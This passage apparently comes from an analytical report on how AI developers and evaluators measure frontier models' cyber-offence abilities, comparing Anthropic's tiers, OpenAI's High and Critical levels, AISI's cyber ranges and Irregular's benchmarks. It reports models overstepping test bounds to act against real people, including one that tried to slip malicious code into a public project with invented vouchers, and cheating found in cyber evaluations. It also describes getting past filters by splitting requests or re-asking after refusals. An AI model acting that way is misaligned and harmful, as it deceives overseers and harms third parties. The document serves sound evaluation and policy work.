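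Whether a capability threshold separates two models can depend on whether it measures finding flaws or exploiting them. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are practically equal at finding flaws, so a discovery threshold would put them in the same category. An exploit threshold could easily separate them, because Mythos 5.1 hijacked four times as many programs as Opus 5.

### Why defenders want exploits too

In daily use, finding flaws and exploiting them are harder to separate. An automated search produces many suspected flaws that someone has to check, and a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview's main advantage in discovery was probably in this checking, with fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws were serious. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, also reported few false alarms. So did curl's developers, although four of the five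 problems the model reported to them were false.

False alarms take up maintainers' time because someone has to investigate them. Suppose, with invented figures, that checking a report takes four hours. If one report in ten is real, a maintainer spends 40 hours for every real flaw. If nine in ten are real, that falls to about four and a half hours. A model that raises fewer false alarms could therefore make defenders several times more productive, even if it finds no more flaws.

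Exploits also show how serious a flaw is. Carlini and colleagues write that, from reading the code, they might have assumed a standard defence made a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD harmless. They noticed that the defence did not apply there only after the model's exploit worked. Cloudflare and the security firm Palo Alto Networks found that the model could combine several minor flaws into one serious exploit, so they knew which minor flaws to fix first. When contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports, they agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases.

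However, many flaws can be confirmed without an exploit, because they make the program crash and standard tools can recognise the crash as genuine. Opus 4.6 almost never managed to write an exploit by itself, yet the 112 Firefox flaws it found that Anthropic sent to Mozilla were all real. Being able to write exploits helps more with confirming flaws that cause no crash, such as a login check that lets the wrong person in, and with judging how severe a flaw is.

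Anthropic did not set out to train Mythos Preview to find or exploit flaws. Carlini and colleagues attribute both skills to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, which also make a model better at repairing software. Developers therefore can't easily build a model that is good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them. They can test the two skills separately and restrict how people use them, but blocking all exploit development would deprive defenders of their best way to confirm a flaw.

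### Anthropic's two cyber tiers

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's Senate Bill 53. The Mythos 5 system card describes the framework's two cyber tiers. In Tier 1, a model gives meaningful technical help with cyber operations that use known techniques, but large operations still depend on people. In Tier 2, it can conduct operations "completely and autonomously, with novel offensive capability development and adaptive persistence". Adaptive persistence roughly means keeping access to a system while its defenders respond.

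Neither tier's definition mentions discovery or exploit development by name, and the gap between the tiers is very large. A model could write an exploit for nearly every flaw it is given and remain in Tier 1, as long as a person still has to choose the targets and manage the operation. Tier 2 seems to require full autonomy, new methods and persistence, so a model that falls short on any one of them would stay below it.

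In June, Anthropic put Mythos 5 in Tier 1, although the model equalled or beat Mythos Preview on all of the company's own tests. Some of the evidence for the lower rating came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which found that the model could take over a small, weakly protected simulated network but not a similar one with basic defences. Anthropic still considered the test results strong enough to add safeguards beyond what it thought the tier required. This was the second time in two months that it had acted on a partial capability when no threshold required it to.

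In September, Mythos 5.1 also stayed in Tier 1, but Anthropic wrote that it was "getting closer to Tier 2" because it completed more and more tasks by itself. Anthropic kept it in the lower tier because the company had "yet to see novel offensive capability". Whether that is true depends on what counts as novel. In May, Cheng and colleagues had described an exploit by Mythos Preview that was more reliable than any publicly known one for the same flaw. One ExploitBench author recognised the plan because he and another expert had once discussed it privately and dismissed it as too complicated. The model had carried it out without any public description to follow. Either Mythos Preview had already met part of the Tier 2 description in the spring, or the framework needs a clearer definition of novel offensive capability.

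Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar complaint about the thresholds in Anthropic's other policy. He writes that scores rise a little with every model, and the company then decides by feel whether the model has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of these decisions are good, but he wants to know beforehand what score would have changed them. The cyber tiers have the same weakness because Anthropic defines them in words, without scores.

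### Drawing the line in the safeguards

Anthropic's safeguards distinguish between the steps of an attack more finely than its tiers do. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in the Mythos Preview card, the company classed finding flaws as "dual use", meaning that it often has harmless uses. It put exploit development in a stricter class, "high risk dual use", where misuse could do significant harm. Project Glasswing partners could use the model for both. For future models on general release, Anthropic planned to block most requests in the stricter class.

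The first such model came two months after Mythos Preview, when Anthropic released one model under two names. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and the company worked with the US government on its release, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Fable 5 went to everyone, with automatic filters that pass risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. When Anthropic ran ExploitBench through Fable 5, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 exchanges on average. At first, the filters also applied to many requests to find flaws, so both attackers and ordinary programmers lost a useful tool.

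Anthropic changed its restrictions in September. Fable 5.1 lets any user search for flaws in source code, the text programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the form in which most companies sell software. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of their own products, while attackers often have only the compiled program. This reasoning is weaker for open-source software, such as Linux and Firefox, because attackers can read the source code too. They can use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in it, but the filters should stop them from using the model to write exploits.

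Another difficulty with filters that judge requests by the step they belong to is that a person can sometimes get help with parts of a task that the model would refuse as a whole. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get working exploits out of Fable 5.1. It never obtained a complete one from that model alone, but it reported 11 possible failures of the safeguards. Anthropic did not count 10 of these as failures. By Anthropic's account, the testers had split a task into requests that were each defensive or educational, which the rules therefore allowed.

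In November, Anthropic kept offering one model at two levels of access, and organisations doing defensive work can now apply for the less restricted version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mythos 5.2 is better at finding flaws than its predecessor, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026). Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic maintains its protection is as strong as before. If so, most of the requests that the filters stopped blocking came from people who were not attacking anyone.

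## Testing the whole attack: the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

The exploits that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview are only one part of an attack. To test whether a model can do the rest, evaluators have to put it inside a network and give it a goal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built two cyber ranges for this purpose and has tested more than a dozen models on the larger one.

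### Two simulated networks

The larger range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in. It has to reach a protected internal database and steal the contents. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual set-up. The model has a standard set of security tools and a simple program that lets it type a command, see the result and choose the next command. It can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. The software condenses the earlier parts of long runs so that the model can continue.

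AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and records how far each run gets. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that has completed 16 steps has done less than half of the work.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the equipment that runs machinery in a plant. Part of the attack goes through office-type computers.

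### How far the models got

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. A few weeks later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights). UK AISI / CAISI (2026) compare it with GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open-weight model in cyber.

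| Model | Average steps on The Last Ones (of 32) | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 |

The strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps by July. The best completion rates among publicly released closed models were six and seven out of ten. The early version of Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, but the newer version finished it in three of ten attempts.

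An average score can obscure how often a model completes the attack. The early Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, but three of its ten runs completed all 32, so the other seven must have stopped at around step 18 on average, only slightly further than Opus 4.6. Most of its lead came from those three runs, which matter far more than the average to someone worried about completed attacks.

Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%. The apparent doubling between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be partly luck, although the newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

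### Networks that nobody defends

Neither range had active defenders or defensive software when AISI ran these tests, and models were not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. The designers had also built in a working attack route, which a real network may not have. AISI therefore concluded from Mythos Preview's success only that the model could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

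Because the ranges lack defences, a model's success in them is less alarming and its failure should be more reassuring. A model that can't get through an undefended network is unlikely to do better in a defended one. This reasoning holds only if the test brought out the model's full ability. A real attacker may also have advantages that the ranges don't offer, such as a choice among thousands of companies and a human partner who can help when the model gets stuck.

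Even basic defences can make a difference, as they did when AISI tested Mythos 5. In July 2026, some models also encountered human defenders by accident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on tests in the style of The Last Ones, which compared an existing range with a new one. AISI had given the models open internet access and turned off their developers' cyber filters. In ten runs, models went outside the test and acted against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 recorded actions. In the worst case, a model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it, but the project's human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm but wrote that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

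Success on a range can also overstate a model's ability if the model took a shortcut. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Google had earlier found the same problem with Gemini 3 Pro.

However, some weaknesses that models find in ranges also exist in real systems. AISI asked several models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform. One found a five-step chain that would let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data, and the search cost less than £150. AISI's engineers could follow the chain but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

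### Single tasks and complete operations

Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, has a similar test called CyScenarioBench. In each of its several scenarios, a model has to carry out a whole multi-stage operation, including planning, adapting and recovering from mistakes. Irregular also tests models on single tasks, so readers can compare a model's results on both. The figures below come from Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, which covers GPT-5.2-Codex, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers the two later OpenAI models.

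| Model | Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | Single tasks: avoiding detection | Complete scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 80% | – | none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85% | 51% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 52% | 59% |

GPT-5.2-Codex was good at the parts of an attack but never completed a scenario. According to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 matched stronger models in technical depth on limited tasks but also solved no scenario, and its main weakness was sustaining long chains in which each step depends on the last. In late 2025, Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* had traced this weakness to models losing sight of the overall plan, forgetting what they had learned about the network, and failing to change course at a dead end.

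The later models have overcome much of this, and small gains in reliability may explain a good deal of the improvement. If a model had an 88% chance of completing each step of a ten-step scenario, it would finish the scenario 28% of the time. At 95% per step, it would finish 60% of the time. Those totals are close to the scores of Sol and Astra, although real scenarios don't have ten equal and independent steps. A developer who measured only single tasks would see a modest rise from one model to the next while the rate of completed operations doubled.

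Astra's average success rate was 59%, but it succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that in an earlier test, Sol solved seven of eleven scenarios at least once, with an average of 28%. The number of scenarios solved at least once matters more when an attacker can try repeatedly, and the average matters more when the attacker has a single chance.

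Unlike the other skills, avoiding detection has not improved. GPT-5.5, Sol and Astra all succeeded at roughly half of the tasks that tested it. In the 2025 Google DeepMind study, hiding was the model's best skill and exploiting flaws its worst. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but that order has since reversed. AISI's ranges carried no penalty for being noticed, so they measured the skills that had improved most but not the ability to avoid detection.

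### Real systems with their defences left on

Another of Irregular's tests, *FrontierCyber*, fills part of this gap by giving the model a real phone, database or other product, often fully up to date, and a fixed goal such as reading a protected file. Nobody has planted a flaw or knows whether there is a way in. The model proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of text that it can reach only by achieving the goal.

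Irregular records partial progress separately. On some phones, for example, it installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the reasoning of a model that should have access only to what a web browser can access, the model has obtained information it shouldn't have, even if it never reaches the goal. A separate trigger for partial capability would need a measure much like this, since it distinguishes a model that found a flaw or built an exploit primitive from one that made no progress.

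GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Irregular ran both models on the same version of the test, which matters because flaws become public and companies repair them. Sol had solved 19 of 197 challenges (about 10%) in the earlier version, so comparing Astra's result with that score would have exaggerated the difference between the models.

Irregular sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty:

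| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty categories below Elite don't seem to predict performance well, because both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Irregular expects some errors in its ratings, since it can't know how hard a challenge is when nobody knows the solution. The scores of zero on Elite challenges are more informative, and match Irregular's overall judgment that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

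In one of its successes, Astra found a new flaw in a common browser and wrote an exploit for it, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, which keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer. Under normal settings an attacker would also need a way through the sandbox, so the test covered only part of an attack. FrontierCyber tests discovery and exploit development on real products, mostly one at a time, while the ranges test long operations on weakly defended networks. Neither set of results shows how a model would do in a long operation against a well-defended company.

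### How much a score depends on the test

Each score so far came from one version of a model, with particular tools and a fixed budget. AISI has measured how much some of these choices affect scores, and the resulting elicitation gap in cyber is large.

The best measurements concern the token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model had finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Even a test with a limit of 10 million tokens would therefore have given every model a completion rate of zero.

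AISI also measures a model's time horizon, which here means the length of task, measured in hours of expert work, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. In February, AISI had estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months, so an evaluator who used the small budget could have underestimated the leading models by about a year of progress. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because the longest task in the set takes an expert only 12 hours.

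Working with Irregular, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised success rates by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain takes more tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only with between 10 and 50 million tokens. Newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones, so a limit that was adequate for last year's models can keep a test from showing much of what this year's can do.

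Attackers can afford these budgets. Based on the prices in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. If a model as expensive as Opus 4.6 succeeded in three runs out of ten, each completed attack would cost about $280, much less than paying an expert for 20 hours.

The software around the model matters too, but nobody has measured its effect as neatly. AISI uses a simple program so it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do with better tools. Irregular reports each model's FrontierCyber score with whichever software worked best. On ExploitBench, one model did better with its developer's tools than with the standard ones.

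The chance of completing an attack also depends on the number of attempts. A model that finishes one run in ten, as Kimi K3 did, has a 65% chance of finishing at least one of the next ten if the runs are independent. Ten failures don't prove that a model can't succeed, because a model with a true success rate of 26% would fail all ten about one time in twenty. In a real network, though, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, who could then block the next one.

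Refusals can make a capable model look weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but asking again a few times got past the refusals. For the closed US models, testers have the developers switch off the outer safeguards. If they tested the public version of Fable 5, the score would reflect its filters more than the model's ability. Both measurements are useful, but only the test without safeguards can show whether the model itself has reached a capability threshold.

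Finally, the model itself may change during testing. Developers save successive versions, called checkpoints, and may give testers an early one. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview that AISI received failed on Cooling Tower, but within weeks AISI had a newer checkpoint, under the same model name, that could finish it. A conclusion based on the April result that the model lacked this capability would have been out of date by the end of May.

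All these measurements come from fields where a model can check its own work, for example by running its code. But on a set of health questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual computing budget. Extra computing may therefore help less when a model gives advice on biology or chemistry, where it often can't test its advice.

### Why an unfinished attack proves little

Any of these problems can spoil a test of a single step, but they are far more likely to spoil a test of a long chain, because one obstacle is enough to end the run. If each step carries a 2% chance that something in the test, such as a missing tool or a misleading instruction, stops a model that has the necessary ability, that model will fail a one-step test 2% of the time. It will fail a 32-step chain about 48% of the time, because its chance of avoiding every obstacle is 0.98^32, or about 52%.

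Suppose a model without the ability always fails, and an evaluator initially gives the model a 50% chance of having it. If the model fails the single step, the evaluator should lower that chance to about 2%. If it fails the whole chain instead, the chance is still about 32%. Repeating the run helps if the obstacle comes and goes, but a missing tool will stop all ten attempts. In AISI's July tests, some instructions wrongly led models to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, and more attempts with the same instructions would not have corrected that.

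Knowing where a run stopped helps evaluators interpret a failure. When the early Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, it got stuck among the ordinary computers, so the result showed almost nothing about its ability to attack industrial equipment. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the record whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long operation. Evaluators could separate these explanations by completing the step for the model and letting it continue.

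Repeated failure at one necessary step, with good tools and a large budget, is therefore better evidence for ruling out a dangerous capability than failure to finish a long chain. In principle, it also rules out the whole attack, since an attacker can't finish without that step. But it is hard to know which steps are necessary. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 failed to gain full control of Chrome's engine with any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so with an average of 20. A threshold based on that test would have put Kimi K3 well below the dangerous level. Yet it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, because an attacker can take over a poorly defended network without exploits of that quality.

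## OpenAI's High and Critical cyber levels: GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two cyber levels, High and Critical, and a model can reach either one by carrying out whole operations or by finding and exploiting flaws. A model may be good at one and not the other. Kimi K3 could sometimes attack a weakly defended network from start to finish but could not build the best browser exploits, while another model might build excellent exploits and then fail to find its way through a network. A developer with only one kind of cyber threshold has to decide which of these models worries it more, and OpenAI avoided that choice by including both. In the summer of 2026, the ability to find and exploit flaws largely decided how OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

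### What the two levels require

The definitions come from the April 2025 version of the framework. OpenAI calls a model High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", which it can do in either of two ways. A model can also meet the definition of Critical in either of two ways.

| Level | Whole operations | Finding and exploiting flaws |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automates end-to-end operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Automates the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws |
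| Critical | Devises and carries out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, given only a general goal | Finds zero-days and builds working exploits for them, at all severity levels, in "many hardened real-world critical systems", without human intervention |

A model can reach either level without completing an end-to-end attack, because both entries in the right-hand column require only that it find flaws and exploit them. Finding flaws alone, however many or serious, meets neither level.

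OpenAI introduces the two High alternatives with "including by", so they may be examples rather than a complete list. If so, someone could argue that automated discovery alone removes a bottleneck. OpenAI did not use that argument for either model discussed here.

The two levels are also meant to capture different dangers. OpenAI worries that a model at High could lead to many more attacks of the kinds that already exist, and that one at Critical could lead to unprecedented attacks, such as one person using it to break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI itself.

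OpenAI does not specify how many systems count as "many", which count as "critical", or how a hardened target differs from a reasonably hardened one. Test scores inform the rating, but the final decision is a "holistic judgment". A commentary on the 2025 text, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High level vague and the Critical level extremely high. It also objected to the word "automating", because a model could make human attackers far more effective before it automated anything. The objection applies even more to Critical, where one of the two alternative criteria excludes human intervention and the other lets a person supply only the goal.

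### A precaution that became the normal rating

OpenAI began applying the High level before it was sure that a model had reached it. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the company was already planning as though each new model could be High. It did so because scores had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text.

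GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to receive a High rating, in February 2026. OpenAI said it was "treating" the model as High, meaning that it applied the safeguards as a precaution, without a firm finding that the model met the definition. GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 later received the same rating.

There was less doubt by July, when OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three sizes of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) as High. OpenAI had never before given the smaller models in a family that rating in any field. Sol solved 96.7% of the puzzles in a test that OpenAI had built from ones GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved. A second test for the High level required models to find and exploit flaws in web applications without seeing the source code. Both tests concern the right-hand column of the table, and neither requires a long operation inside a network.

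The precaution gave OpenAI five months of practice with High safeguards before the evidence became strong. But the High rating then covered every model from GPT-5.3-Codex to Sol, so it no longer distinguished between them, much like Google's cyber alert. Comparing them required looking at how close each one was to Critical.

### Two ways to score an unfinished exploit

How close a model looks depends on how the test scores incomplete work. Two of the tests OpenAI uses, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, score it in opposite ways. Both start from known flaws, so they measure exploit development but not the discovery of flaws.

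*ExploitBench* (2026) gives partial credit. For each of its 41 flaws in Chrome's engine, a grader checks for 16 separate results, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, through several exploit primitives, to running any code the attacker chooses. The grader runs each exploit several times under changed conditions so that one lucky success does not count. The paper also reports how often models that reach one step go on to the next, which shows where they get stuck more directly than a total score does.

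ExploitGym gives no partial credit, so a model that only achieves an exploit primitive scores zero. The version OpenAI ran has 869 flaws, and for each one the model receives an input that triggers it. The model succeeds only if it runs code on the target and retrieves a hidden text, and a second model confirms that it used the intended flaw.

The two scoring methods can give very different results. Suppose model A achieves eight of the 16 results on each of the 41 flaws but never runs its own code, while model B achieves all 16 on 20 flaws and none on the other 21. With partial credit, A scores 50% and B scores 49%. Without it, A scores zero and B still scores 49%. A criminal who wants finished exploits would get none from A, but a skilled exploit writer might value it highly because it provides a good start on every flaw.

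Partial credit is therefore better for early warning, and all-or-nothing scoring is better for judging whether a model is already dangerous on its own. But an average of partial scores can't distinguish A from B, so a warning based on ExploitBench would have to specify which of the 16 results it depends on.

Scoring rules can also change the result. In July, OpenAI pooled five attempts at each flaw, so a model could get credit for a combination of steps that it had never achieved in one attempt. In September, OpenAI changed the rule to match the test's public leaderboard and gave full credit for a flaw if any attempt ended in running code, which raised scores slightly. A company that had set a threshold at a fixed score would have had to adjust it.

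### GPT-5.6 Sol: exploit primitives but no complete chain

In July, OpenAI relied mainly on its own test, VulnLMP, to decide whether Sol was Critical. It used neither of the two tests above for that decision, and listed both as "informational", with no threshold.

In VulnLMP, OpenAI gave the model the source code of widely used, hardened programs, including browsers, and software that could pursue many lines of investigation in parallel over long periods. There were no fixed puzzles, so the model had to decide where to look, build its own tools, discard misleading crashes and try to turn a real flaw into an exploit. A crash counted only as a lead unless the model produced a repeatable result that passed checks outside its control.

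Sol sustained research campaigns for several days. In its best runs, it found credible flaws in hardened programs and built exploit primitives from some of them. In one case, it gained controlled access through a flaw that GPT-5.5 could only use to crash the program. But it never produced a complete working exploit for any target in its standard configuration. OpenAI concluded that Sol was High and not Critical, and applied the same conclusion to Terra and Luna because they did worse than Sol on easier tests.

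According to OpenAI, the bottleneck was "not breadth of search, but exploit development judgement". Discovery had become easy for Sol, which had plenty of leads, but weaponization still held it back. The model had trouble deciding which leads deserved a long investigation, turning crashes into controlled primitives, and recognising the flaws that could never do more than crash a program.

This is better evidence that the model is below Critical than a failed run on a cyber range, because the same step stopped the model on several targets. OpenAI describes the campaigns as "supervised and redirected over time". If people did some of the redirecting, the failure is even stronger evidence, since Critical requires success without them. But OpenAI did not publish how many targets or runs there were or how much compute was used, so outsiders can't work out how high a success rate the test would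 have missed.

A person could supply what Sol lacked. An experienced exploit writer knows which crashes are worth a week's work and, given Sol's leads and primitives, might have finished some of the exploit chains that Sol could not. The Critical definition doesn't cover this case, because it describes what a model does without human intervention. OpenAI addressed it indirectly through safeguards. It wrote that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and it placed barriers along that chain, including filters that blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those of earlier models.

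Other results were closer to the Critical threshold than the headline rating suggests. Irregular reported that Sol had found and exploited zero-days in real products, including one that let users with read-only access to a common database change or delete its contents. Sol therefore had some of the ability described in the Critical definition, but not at "all severity levels" or in "many hardened" systems. A model can also meet the definition by carrying out whole operations, and OpenAI had results from AISI on this. Sol finished The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts. It did not finish Doing Life, a range with anti-virus software on every machine, but reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts.

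### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

On August 7, 29 days after the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on tests that were a few days old. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

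By then OpenAI had changed its tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company retired the puzzles it had used for High because models had reached the top of the scale. It also retired VulnLMP, in favour of automated tests and assessments led by experts. The main results that allow a comparison with Sol come from the card and from the launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*:

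| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find a flaw in a browser's engine and show that it is real | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| ExploitBench | Exploit a known flaw, with partial credit | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit a known flaw, without partial credit | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench with flaws from June–August 2026 | Exploit a recently disclosed flaw | 5.5% | 39.0% |
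| Sandbox Bench | Find and exploit flaws in software resembling parts of OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is the least informative figure in the table. The software flaws in the benchmark are old enough to have been in Astra's training data, and OpenAI suspects that this inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to break in.

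For this reason, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39% on these, which is a better measure of its skill. But the fall from 100% to 39% does not measure how much Astra had memorised, because the first figure includes partial credit over five attempts, while the second appears to be the rate at which Astra managed to run its own code. Comparing the two models on the second set is sounder, because neither had an obvious chance to study those flaws, and Astra succeeded seven times as often as Sol.

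OpenAI meant this test to cover only exploit development, but Astra also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an exploit chain. Presumably the assigned flaw was not enough to complete the chain, so Astra searched for others. A model that is good enough at both discovery and exploit development may combine them without being asked, which makes a threshold that treats them as separate abilities harder to apply.

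The gains fit OpenAI's July diagnosis. The discovery score rose by about six percentage points, and the scores that depend on finished exploits rose much more, as they had from Opus 4.8 to Mythos Preview. But Sol was already near the top of the discovery test, so there was little room for a larger gain. OpenAI had also found errors in the test's public grader and replaced it with a stricter check.

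Irregular also estimated that each success with Astra cost about a third as much as with Sol, assuming the same price per token. For an attacker who can try many targets, a cost reduction of that size matters about as much as a higher success rate.

### The browser and the operating system

The strongest evidence came from assessments led by OpenAI's experts. They gave Astra the source code of real, hardened software, along with ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants, and told it to find unknown flaws in the software and compromise it. According to OpenAI, the experts monitored the work for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

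The first target was a widely used browser. After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit chain that escaped the sandbox. The experts then noticed that this version lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. With the final exploit, opening a single file in the browser let Astra run commands on the computer.

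The second target was the core of a hardened operating system. Within 12 hours, Astra found several unknown flaws and used them to give an ordinary user account full control of the system. An attacker would first need access to an ordinary account. The browser chain provides roughly that kind of access, but OpenAI does not report that Astra combined the two in one attack.

Astra completed all of weaponization, turning an unknown flaw into a working means of harm. This goes further than Irregular's browser test, in which the sandbox was off, and further than anything OpenAI reported for Sol, which reached exploit primitives in hardened programs but did not get past them.

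### Does this amount to "many" systems?

The Critical definition requires working exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI has strong evidence about some parts of this requirement but only thin evidence about others.

The term "real-world" is the best supported. Besides the browser and the operating system, the evidence includes Astra's 86 successes in FrontierCyber. One of the model's findings was a flaw that would let someone without an account read and change any data in a widely used cloud database. The severity of these results is also clear, since a browser exploit chain that ends in control of the computer is among the most serious software exploits.

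The evidence for "many hardened" is weaker. OpenAI describes only two successful attacks on hardened targets in any detail. It says its experts tested targets "including" these two, so there may have been others, but the card doesn't give their results. Two successes in two attempts would be much stronger evidence than two in twenty. Irregular observed no success against a fully hardened target. Its tests may have allowed less time or fewer copies of the model than OpenAI's 41 hours and 64 copies, or its targets may have been harder.

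"Critical systems" is the weakest part. Some of OpenAI's worst-case scenarios for Astra involve industrial control systems and international finance, but the card reports no test on either. A browser is critical only indirectly, because staff at nearly every organisation, including hospitals and power companies, use one.

A defender of the rating could reply that leading browsers and operating systems are among the best-protected software, so a model that breaks both in a couple of days can probably break many less protected systems. This inference is reasonable, but it rests on only two cases. Astra also had the source code, which the makers of much industrial and military software never publish. Lacking it would probably be a smaller obstacle than it sounds, because Astra solved 88% of the tasks at the first attempt on a test of understanding programs without their source code.

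Read strictly, the public evidence shows that Astra can build zero-day exploits for some hardened systems and many ordinary ones. OpenAI treated this as "many well-protected systems". That seems the right choice, because overestimating Astra's abilities causes some delay and inconvenience, while underestimating them would have meant selling the model with weaker protections.

There is less evidence for the other alternative, carrying out whole operations. In Irregular's tests, Astra's success rate averaged 59% on multi-stage scenarios and 52% on avoiding detection. Astra's card has no cyber range results from AISI, while Sol's did. OpenAI's plain-language summary of the rating mentions only finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI thus applied the framework's highest level because of a partial capability, before anyone had publicly shown that Astra could carry out a novel end-to-end attack on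 a hardened organisation.

Anthropic's wording might have produced a different result, because its Tier 2 requires fully autonomous operations and excellent exploits alone would not satisfy it. Mythos Preview might likewise have met OpenAI's threshold in April because of its zero-day exploits. The two companies could classify models differently on similar evidence because OpenAI joins its criteria with "or", while Anthropic requires all of them together.

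### What "halt further development" meant in practice

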